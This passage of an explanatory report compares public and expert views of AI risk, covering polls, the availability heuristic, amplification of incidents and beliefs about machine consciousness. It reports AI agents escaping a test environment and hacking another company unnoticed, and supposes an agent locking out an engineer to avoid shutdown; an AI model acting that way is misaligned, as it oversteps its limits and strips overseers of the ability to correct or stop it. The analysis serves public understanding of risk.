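| People losing the ability to make their own decisions | 62% | Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th for severity, 8th for concern |
| More economic inequality | 54% | Inequality and unemployment | As for jobs |
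| Human extinction | 33% | None | – |

The percentages measure different things. In the poll, 73% of people chose the words "high risk", while the panel's 21% is an average estimate of probability. The pollsters also chose five outcomes, whereas the panel's list mixes outcomes with causes such as competition between developers, which could contribute to hacking, unemployment or extinction. The panel treated unemployment and inequality as one risk, and rated only risks its members claimed expertise on.

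Directly comparing public and expert views on extinction could be misleading. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Someone who agreed with that figure might still tell a pollster that the risk is high, because a 3% chance of everyone dying is a lot. So the 33% could include people whose estimates are no higher than the forecasters'.

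Cyberattacks rank near the top of both the public's and the experts' lists. The two groups differ most clearly over people's ability to make decisions without AI, which worries most Americans. The expert panel rated the most similar risk on its list among the least severe, but that risk came eighth when panellists named the three risks that concerned them most, so even the experts' ranking depended on the question.

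There is also some reason to doubt the panel's probabilities. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, since one event could count under several risks. But unless the risks overlap heavily, the panel either expected a catastrophe by 2030 or gave numbers that were too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records.

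### Faults that users can't see

Most of these surveys are about AI's possible uses or effects, so they are less informative about how a chatbot behaves. A question about "AI in medicine" could cover a chatbot that invents a dose, one that reveals a patient's name, and one that works perfectly.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its survey on the ways systems fail. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 types of failure, and gave them to 960 Americans. In one scenario, Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts to someone who asked for a nut-free one. In another, it tells the owner of a dog with diarrhoea that the dog is at the end of its life and lists clinics that will put it down.

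Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in the answer, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that come from how developers design and release a system, including the improper collection and use of data. For example, the chatbot Waso suggests a trip because the user hasn't been on one for months, although the user hasn't mentioned this recently. A person might welcome the suggestion without asking how the chatbot got the information.

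The survey doesn't show whether people rate these failures as more or less dangerous than experts do, because Li and colleagues recruited their eight experts to check which failure each scenario represented, not to serve as a comparison group. Even so, the result fits Brauner and colleagues' finding that experts saw more risk in biased AI. A user can notice a false date in one answer, but may need hundreds of answers to notice that a system treats one group of people worse than another.

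People who know chatbots mainly through their answers will probably ask for rules about accuracy. Fewer will ask what data a company may collect or how it must test a product before release. If an organiser treats silence on those subjects as approval, the resulting rules will be too lenient for people who would have objected if they had known about these issues.

### Flattery, deception and acting without permission

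These surveys poorly cover some of the behaviours that most concern AI safety researchers. None of Brauner and colleagues' 71 scenarios describes a chatbot that flatters, lies to or manipulates its user. Saeri and colleagues group deception and manipulation with weapons development and a system's ability to spread copies of itself under "dangerous capabilities", so we can't tell how severe the panel would have considered deception alone. A low rating also doesn't always mean that a behaviour is harmless, because people may not recognise it as manipulation, as Shi and colleagues found with flattery.

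There is better evidence about AI that acts without permission. The German public thought it fairly likely that people would lose control of AI within ten years, giving this a likelihood score of 18, while the experts thought it unlikely and scored it −24. But the experts were more inclined than the public to expect AI to make independent decisions that affect people's lives, scoring this 57 to the public's 34.

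According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 American adults found that most worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Saeri and colleagues' panel made a similar distinction. An AI system's attack on a bank belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if a criminal ordered it, but would fit better under dangerous capabilities if nobody did. The October poll's question about "AI hacking secure computer systems" covers both kinds of attack, although they call for different rules.

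### Which experts should count?

Brauner and colleagues counted 119 people as AI experts, but more than half of them did not describe themselves that way. When asked about their knowledge of AI, 11 called it basic and 51 said they were well informed. The researchers accepted anyone with at least basic knowledge and more than a year's experience in the field. This is a reasonable way to recruit people who work with AI, but a machine-learning student may know little about how often chatbots harm patients.

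Even people with similar training disagree about the largest risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average answers varied with their jobs:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
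|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups gave similar answers about whether advanced systems will try to preserve themselves. They disagreed much more about whether people could switch such a system off. This second difference may be the crux of their disagreement, since a drive for self-preservation is much less alarming in a machine that people can switch off.

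The figures for safety researchers come from about ten people at most (9.3% of respondents), and the averages are consistent with there being only seven. Most of these researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the other groups may also be unrepresentative.

Field also found that 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents tended to know least about AI safety research, and Field suggests that this unfamiliarity contributes to their lack of concern. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers.

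Selection affects the other expert samples as well. Some members of Saeri and colleagues' panel nominated themselves, and people who volunteer to assess AI's risks are probably more worried than most of their colleagues. Pew's conference speakers may be less worried than most. They also disagreed among themselves, with 60% of those at universities having little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business.

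The gap between the public and experts can therefore grow, shrink or reverse depending on which experts the researchers invite. The public is also divided. In the October poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of AI increasing inequality, a 30-point gap almost as large as the one between Pew's experts and the public over job loss.

For questions about a particular behaviour, it makes sense to ask people who have seen its results. A pharmacist is a good judge of whether a chatbot's advice would injure someone, and a security engineer is a good judge of whether an AI system could escape a test environment. Neither has special authority on whether AI will leave people lonelier in 2045.

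### Does the public overrate the danger?

The public sees somewhat more danger overall than most of the AI experts in these surveys, but ranks the dangers in much the same way. The public probably also underrates some risks. Bias and the misuse of data are the most likely examples, because experts have the greatest advantage when judging a danger requires knowing how a system was built.

Showing that the public overrates a risk is harder. Accident records may eventually show whether the German public was too afraid of self-driving cars, but no such record exists for AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which experts predicted future developments only slightly better than laypeople. More knowledge also does not always make people less afraid. Li and colleagues describe a study in which the people who knew most about ChatGPT perceived greater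 risks from it.

One test of these fears came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew at first.

The incident makes it hard to dismiss fear of AI hacking as fantasy. But the October poll came after the news, so its 73% was partly a response to the incident. We can't estimate from one break-in how often others will happen, and we learn almost nothing from it about ordinary chatbots. An agent breaking into a company's computers would give Ruth no reason to raise her estimate of the harm from answers about medicines.

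The incident mainly challenges the experts who expected AI to become more independent without becoming harder to control. It did not show that people can no longer control AI, which was the German scenario. But 35% of Field's respondents had agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and a company can't turn off an agent for misbehaving until it notices the misbehaviour. The incident fits better with the views of the specialists on the Delphi panel, who had ranked dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks the previous autumn, although their estimates were for catastrophes far larger than this break-in.

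The incident also involved the kind of fault that Li and colleagues' participants tended to miss. Someone who reads that AI has hacked a company may ask for a rule that AI must never hack. Developers could adopt that rule and still run tests that an agent can escape. Someone who knew how the break-in happened might instead ask for rules on how developers isolate agents during tests, who watches the agents, and how quickly developers must warn anyone affected.

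## Do publicised AI incidents change what people want restricted?

Most people learn from the news, rather than first-hand or from someone they know, about incidents such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system or a chatbot harming someone. They can learn something true about the technology from a report, but it also gives them an example that comes easily to mind. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic.

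The shortcut usually works, because common events are generally easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when an event is memorable for some other reason. This may explain some of the mistakes participants made in the earlier study of 41 causes of death, which Sarah Lichtenstein and others published in 1978. According to Slovic and colleagues, participants thought homicide killed more people than diabetes and about as many as stroke, when stroke actually killed about 11 times as many people as homicide. The causes they overestimated tended to be dramatic, while those they underestimated killed one person at a time and were common in non-fatal form.

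Newspapers had a similar bias. Barbara Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two American papers and found more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed far more people. Participants also judged causes of death to be more frequent when the papers covered them more, with a correlation of at least 0.85 after controlling for the true number of deaths. Coverage may have shaped people's beliefs, but editors may also have printed what their readers already feared.

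Experiments are better evidence of cause, because the researchers decide who sees what. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who saw a full list of reasons why a car might not start thought a failure more likely than people who saw a shortened list. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to read a news story about a death and then estimate how common various dangers were. The story raised their estimates for unrelated dangers as much as for similar ones, so it probably affected readers by upsetting them rather than by informing them.

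A similar experiment on AI could give half the participants an account of an AI agent's break-in, then ask everyone which rules they want. If the account increased support for limits on medical answers as much as for rules about isolating agents, it would be hard to attribute the change to what participants had learned from it.

### Why a small accident can have large effects

In *Perception of risk*, Slovic describes accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A much smaller accident at a nuclear reactor can cause alarm around the world if people take it as a warning of worse to come.

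The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, thought the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power, and operators around the world ran their reactors less.

Kasperson and colleagues try to explain how this happens. They describe news of an accident passing through "amplification stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and groups of friends. People at each station select part of what they hear, interpret it, attach values to it and pass on a new version. Concern can grow or shrink along the way. People tend to find a factual claim more believable when they hear it several times, especially from different sources.

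Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, partly because the reaction to an accident does real harm of its own. Their point about harm is fair, but how often reactors melt down is still a question of fact, and people can get it wrong. They also admit that they offer a framework and not a full theory, so it may be better at explaining a public reaction afterwards than at predicting one.

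In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a process called the availability cascade. Someone with little information hears others express a fear and takes this as evidence that the fear is justified. When she repeats it, the next person takes her concern as further evidence. Others express the same fear because they don't want to seem callous. Activists, journalists or companies can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a well-chosen case. A poll taken during a cascade could record near-unanimous concern even if almost everyone's concern came from the same few reports.

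### One event reported ten times

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 10% chance that AI agents often escape from their developers' tests, and a 90% chance that they rarely do. Her odds that escapes are common are therefore 1 to 9. She then learns that an agent has escaped. She thinks this was four times likelier to happen if escapes are common than if they are rare. To update her odds, she multiplies them by four:

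1/9 × 4 = 4/9

Odds of 4 to 9 mean 4 chances in 13, or about 31%. She should be considerably more worried than before, but still think escapes are probably rare.

Over the next week she sees nine more reports of the same escape. If she treats each as a new event, she multiplies by four ten times instead of once:

1/9 × 4¹⁰ ≈ 116,500

She would then be almost certain that escapes are common, even though she had learned of only one. Nobody does this calculation in their head, but someone who sees the same story everywhere for a week may form much the same impression.

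| What Nadia takes into account (all figures invented) | Odds that escapes are common | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One escape | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent escapes | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| One escape, counted ten times | about 116,500 to 1 | over 99.99% |

The later reports may still be worth reading. They could confirm that the first was accurate, or reveal a separate escape at another company.

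Nadia's values determine whether her new belief should change the rule she wants. If she would support compulsory outside inspection of these tests once the chance exceeded 25%, a single escape gives her good reason to change her mind. If her threshold is 50%, one escape isn't enough, and she would change her mind only if she counted it more than once. So a rise in support for a restriction after an incident could come from learning or overreaction.

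The number four is also a guess. If an escape was almost bound to happen whether or not developers were careless, learning of one should hardly change her odds. If an escape was nearly impossible unless developers were careless, the right number could be far higher than four. This partly supports people who worry more about a reactor accident than a train crash. A single accident can be very informative about a technology with a short record, while one more train crash adds little to a long one.

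### Deaths linked to chatbots

In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots as companions, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. Both families alleged that a chatbot had contributed to their son's death. In October 2025, California enacted a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The same month, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

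The timing suggests that the deaths helped bring about these restrictions. But legislators and a company made the decisions, perhaps in response to the families or the lawsuits, so the restrictions are poor evidence of how much the wider public changed its mind. To measure that, pollsters would have to ask the same question about companion chatbots before and after news of the deaths.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 4% of US adults said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support. Few adults can therefore judge these uses from experience, and many of the rest may think first of a lawsuit.

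People might overestimate how much a user's suicide, by itself, reveals about a chatbot. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide each year. With these invented figures, 10,000 users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Learning that someone who died had used it is therefore weak evidence that it contributed. A record of the conversation is much better evidence. If it shows the chatbot encouraging suicide, the chatbot is clearly capable of doing so, although one conversation can't show how often it does.

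Knowing that a harm is possible is enough to justify some rules. A rule against encouraging suicide takes away nothing that people value, so B in the earlier inequality is close to zero, and even a very small p justifies the rule. A ban on companion chatbots for everyone under 18 would take away something that some teenagers value, so whether to support it depends much more on how often these chatbots do harm and how often they help, which can't be estimated from a few lawsuits.

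### Polls before and after the break-in

The agent break-in that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 is easier to study because pollsters had been asking all year about the pace of AI. If the news made people want more restraint, the share who said AI was moving too fast should have risen afterwards.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
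| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The best comparison is between two YouGov polls that seem to have used the same question. Before the break-in, YouGov (2026) found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late July, after the break-in had been reported, YouGov found 63%. The July poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier poll's was similar, the true change could have ranged from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. A large rise is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

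Pew's 63% is hard to compare with the 64% in AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Pew published its figure in June but collected the answers in February, seven months before AP-NORC's poll. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Almost nobody was undecided in AP-NORC's poll, according to the full figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

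Without that option, some of Pew's undecided respondents would probably have chosen "too quickly", putting its figure between 63% and 79%. AP-NORC's 64% is near the bottom of that range, so opinion may even have become less critical of the pace. The difference in wording matters because such differences can shift results by more than the changes at issue here. YouGov found 71% saying "too fast" in early May, when everyone in its sample gave an opinion, six points more than in its poll three weeks later.

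The overall figures may also hide changes within the parties. Between YouGov's two matching polls, the share saying "too quickly" rose from 59% to 65% among independents but fell from 66% to 56% among Republicans. Margins of error are wider for such groups. For example, Ipsos (2026) gave a margin of 2.8 points for all 1,271 people in a May poll and 5.0 for Republicans. A ten-point fall is still more than chance would usually produce, and one would expect a rise if the break-in had frightened people. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, which may have influenced Republicans, though these polls didn't test that.

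The Reuters/Ipsos polls seem to show more movement. According to The Straits Times, 39% of Americans said in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's margin was the same, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

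The rise of 3 points is smaller than that. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by at least 3 points about one time in six. The latest figure is the highest, which is also unremarkable, because the last of seven monthly polls would be the highest one time in seven if they varied only by chance.

Even if the rise is real, it can't measure the immediate effect of the break-in, because people already knew about the incident in August. It could reflect later reports about the incident or something else that happened in September.

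Public opinion of AI was worsening well before the summer. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from mid-March in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April. Support for restrictions was already high. In an August 2025 poll reported in *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025), 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 67% expected AI to have consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. For many of these people, the break-in may have confirmed what they already believed.

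Some evidence points the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Answers about how serious the risks are may change after an incident even when answers about AI's pace do not, because someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast has no stronger answer to give.

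None of these questions measures which restrictions people want. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, although the break-in had nothing to do with jobs. A poll could better measure the incident's effect by comparing support for rules that might have prevented it, such as requirements to isolate agents during tests, with support for unrelated rules.

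### Warnings from the industry

By mid-September, people were also hearing warnings from AI companies. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought a slowdown would be good. A researcher at Anthropic had also publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. The CBS News poll from that week found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. The companies were asking for much the same thing, so respondents may have taken the idea from them. They could equally have reached it by weighing the dangers against the medical advances and the competition with China that they also mentioned.

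Warnings from inside an industry may be unusually persuasive. Kasperson and colleagues note that people tend to distrust a nuclear company's reassurances because they doubt the company is impartial. A company that calls for its own industry to slow down appears to be arguing against its interests, although sceptics may suspect it of wanting rules that would burden its competitors more than itself.

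Discussing a danger makes it easier to imagine, whatever the evidence for it. In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, warned of a remote risk that new organisms might contaminate the outside world. At first people praised their sense of responsibility. But according to Slovic and colleagues, the scariest scenarios then received the most publicity, and the researchers soon regretted raising the subject.

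The warnings and the break-in may be related, though. If a company's leaders called for a slowdown partly because of the break-in, the effect of their warning is part of the incident's effect, and subtracting it would understate the incident's importance.

Asking the same people repeatedly would show who changed their minds and avoid mistaking differences between samples for changes of opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of a panel survey, the second ending on 19 July. Most of those answers came before the break-in became widely known. If the centre asked the panel the same questions again, it could compare people who had followed the break-in with people who had only heard the companies' warnings. The comparison would be imperfect because people who follow AI news differ in other ways from those who don't.

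### Harms that produce no story

Kasperson and colleagues also describe the opposite of amplification, in which a serious danger attracts little concern. Their examples include smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in homes. These dangers kill people one at a time, often years after exposure, so journalists rarely have a single event to report.

Some of the harm chatbots do probably goes unreported, because users may never notice that an answer about medicines was wrong or that a system treats one group worse than another. A break-in by an AI agent is much easier to report because it has a date and a victim.

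Cautious rules can also do harm that nobody reports. If a chatbot refuses to say whether a symptom is urgent and the user waits until Monday to see a doctor, she may never know that an answer would have helped. News coverage can therefore lead people not only to misjudge p but also to underestimate B, the benefit a restriction would take away.

Publicity can distort how experts study a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a pesticide also found in fumes from leaded petrol. The public was alarmed about contaminated food and water, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew the fumes were a significant source of exposure.

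Rules that cover only chatbots sold as companions could miss part of the problem in the same way, leaving many people who use chatbots for emotional support unprotected. In Pew's February survey, only 3% of adults said they used Character.ai, while 44% used ChatGPT. The survey also found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, so at least six in ten of those seeking support did not report using them for companionship.

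Past incidents can also limit what people imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which flood-plain residents tended to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to prepare for. Someone who remembers the 2026 break-in as an embarrassment for two companies may find it hard to picture an agent shutting down a hospital's computers.

Concern also fades with time. People buy much more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, then buy less as their memories fade, although the danger does not fall at the same rate. If people react to AI incidents in the same way, a consultation held a month after a break-in could produce stricter rules than one held two years later, even if agents had become no safer.

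## How far do science fiction and the idea of a conscious machine shape fears of AI?

A film can give people an example of a disaster that has never happened. Someone who has read nothing about AI agents may recall a film scene in which a computer refuses to be switched off more easily than anything in the news. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, specialists complained that the best-known stories about AI come from science fiction and distract the public from what the technology can do now. If they are right, some people may be asking for rules to address machines that exist only in films.

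### What people picture

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42% wrote about computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction. The film *AI: Artificial Intelligence* came up six times and *The Terminator* twice.

The researchers also asked about eight common ideas of what AI might do, half of them hopeful and half fearful. These are the answers for five of them:

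| AI might… | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| cater to us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |

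The idea that computers might become more powerful than us, which is the closest to *The Terminator*, worried slightly fewer people than the two ideas about replacing human work and company. Even that idea involves no robot or hostile intention, so someone could believe it without getting it from a film.

Chatbots have since become the most common association. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The share who thought of fiction is probably smaller, since some may have meant factory robots.

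ChatGPT may partly explain the difference between 25% and 8%, but the two surveys were conducted in different countries and used different questions. Pew asked for a "technology", which invites people to name a product. A person's first association with AI may also have little to do with what frightens her. She might think of ChatGPT when she hears "AI" and still picture the Terminator when a pollster asks about losing control of AI.

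### Do stories and wording change people's fears?

Cave and colleagues left open whether films influence the wider public. Researchers could test this directly by showing one group a film about a dangerous AI and another an equally exciting film without one, then asking both groups which rules they want for AI.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared two groups of Americans who took the Sentience Institute's survey on AI, morality and sentience (AIMS) in late 2024. One was nationally representative and had 1,099 people, and the other had 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies.

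The Prolific group read and watched more about AI but saw less danger in it. In the researchers' analysis of this gap, people with more exposure to AI seemed to find it less threatening, other things being equal. But the survey's question about reading and watching covered films, news, product descriptions and academic papers together, so films could still have frightened people while the other material reassured them.

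There is better evidence that non-fiction can change people's views. In a study by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading extracts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers report Bayes factors, which work like the multiplier of four that Nadia applied to her odds. A factor of 10 means the answers are ten times as likely if the reading changed people's views as they are if it did not.

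The factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for fear of losing control of AI, the subject closest to the films. The finding on safety testing is weaker than the factor of 37 suggests, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the later questions may themselves have prompted more doubt.

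Critics also worry about anthropomorphic language, which describes AI as if it were human. Hou and colleagues gave another 718 participants neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without such language. The anthropomorphic version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

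With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. For the articles about language models alone, the evidence on fear of losing control was also inconclusive.

So the wording had little or no immediate effect, at least on people from Prolific, who tend to have more experience of AI than other Americans. It could still matter over time, since another seven or eight pages of such wording may not change the views of someone who has heard for years that chatbots think.

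### Do people believe that chatbots are conscious?

According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), two-thirds of the people in a study by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming thought tools such as ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100, and the two-thirds includes everyone who chose a number above 1, however low.

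In a later study of 410 Americans, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found that 57% chose a number above 1, but the median answer was only 6. Surveys that put the question in other ways also suggest that few people are confident that today's AI is conscious:

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
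| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 US adults | How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | Median 6 |
| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,099 US adults | Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 825 US adults | How likely is it that AI has subjective experience now? | Median 5% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 582 AI researchers | The same | Median 1% |

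The last two rows come from a May 2024 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view, such as seeing something or being in pain. The public and the AI researchers also had similar expectations about when AI would have such experience. The public's median estimate of the chance was 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100, while the researchers' was 25% and 70%.

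Neither group's estimates are clearly mistaken. AI researchers know how models work, but that does not make them authorities on consciousness, and the people who study consciousness disagree. *AI and Consciousness* argues that the experts do not know whether AI could soon be conscious. It gives the example of global workspace theory, which roughly holds that information becomes conscious when many parts of the mind can use it at once. In 2017 the theory's leading advocate, Stanislas Dehaene, and two collaborators argued that a few changes could make a self-driving car conscious.

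People can still be wrong about the signs of consciousness. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot's reflections on its own thinking and its expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. Developers can encourage or discourage such remarks through fine-tuning, so the remarks are weak evidence that the system feels anything. Technical training doesn't always prevent this error. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions and self-awareness.

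### Danger without a mind

Beliefs about consciousness matter here only if they affect what people think is dangerous. A writer in Undark thought the risk of AI destroying civilisation was low, partly because the writer saw no obvious path from today's models to an AI with "hostile intent" or one that could escape all human control.

An AI system can do harm without hostile intent. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a website online, and an engineer then tries to shut down the server the agent runs on. The agent might lock the engineer out to keep the website online, and it could do this without fearing being switched off or feeling anything about the engineer.

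Someone who thinks that only a conscious machine can be dangerous will therefore underestimate p, the chance of harm. In symbols,

p = m × c + (1 − m) × u

where m is the chance that the system is conscious, c is the chance that it does serious harm if it is, and u is the chance that it does serious harm if it isn't. This person sets u to zero. If she puts m at 5% and c at 20%, she gets a p of 1%. If u is really 10%, p is 10.5%, more than ten times her estimate. All of these figures are invented.

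She may also watch for the wrong signs. A chatbot that says it is lonely might worry her more than an agent that never mentions itself but has access to a bank's computers. She might then ask for a rule against chatbots claiming to have feelings. That rule might protect users who become too attached to chatbots, but a developer could follow it without making any agent safer.

It is unclear how many people believe that only a conscious machine could be dangerous. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the public and 46% of AI researchers thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. People who hold that view may still fear an unconscious machine. None of these surveys included a question about whether a machine that feels nothing could be dangerous.

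Another of their findings suggests how the mistake could arise. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no task on the list that most of the researchers thought required it. Someone who shares the public's view and is sure that AI feels nothing could easily underestimate what it can do.

On the other hand, people seem able to imagine intelligence without feeling. Colombatto and colleagues' participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for abilities such as planning and reasoning, but only 12 for emotions such as fear and happiness. They took its advice more often if they thought it intelligent, and slightly less often if they credited it with emotions. In the August 2025 Ipsos poll, 67% of Americans expected AI to have consequences that people could not ultimately control, far more than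 the 17% in AIMS who thought sentient AI already existed. Some of the 67% may expect AI to become conscious first, so the comparison doesn't show whether people think AI could escape human control without consciousness.

Researchers could measure how the belief that an AI is conscious affects fear of it by describing the same AI agent to two groups, telling one that it is conscious and the other that it feels nothing. They could then ask both groups how much harm the agent might do and how strictly its developer should test it.

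Support for banning conscious AI is a poor substitute for such a test. In AIMS, 66% of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, only 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Among those who took a side, support was 43%, still well below the AIMS figure, so the answer seems to depend heavily on the wording or the sample. Some people may also want a ban because they think conscious machines would attack us, which is a factual premise, while others may think it wrong to create something that could suffer.

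### When the film is roughly right

A fear can come from a film and still be accurate. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL kills most of the crew after discovering that two of them plan to disconnect it, which it says would jeopardise the mission. HAL talks as though it has feelings, but the plot would work almost as well if it had none. Like the agent that locks out the engineer, HAL protects itself in order to finish its task, an example of instrumental convergence. Someone who has seen the film may grasp the concept more quickly than someone who has only read the definition.

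Other parts of the films are less helpful. Cave and colleagues suggest that people who imagine AI as a robot may worry about armed machines and overlook biased software, which has no physical form to show on film.

People can also get the fear of losing control of AI from the industry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recount in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that company heads were among those who signed a May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The agent break-in of 2026 has since given people a real example. A respondent who writes "Skynet", the hostile computer network in *The Terminator*, may be using a familiar name for something she learned from the news.

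The Undark article casts doubt on such warnings because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat is easier for a company than dealing with the harm its products already do. That is a reason to check the companies' claims, but a warning that suits a company can still be true.

### Do stories of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of these warnings often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about threats to humanity's existence, some saw five about immediate harms such as bias, some saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

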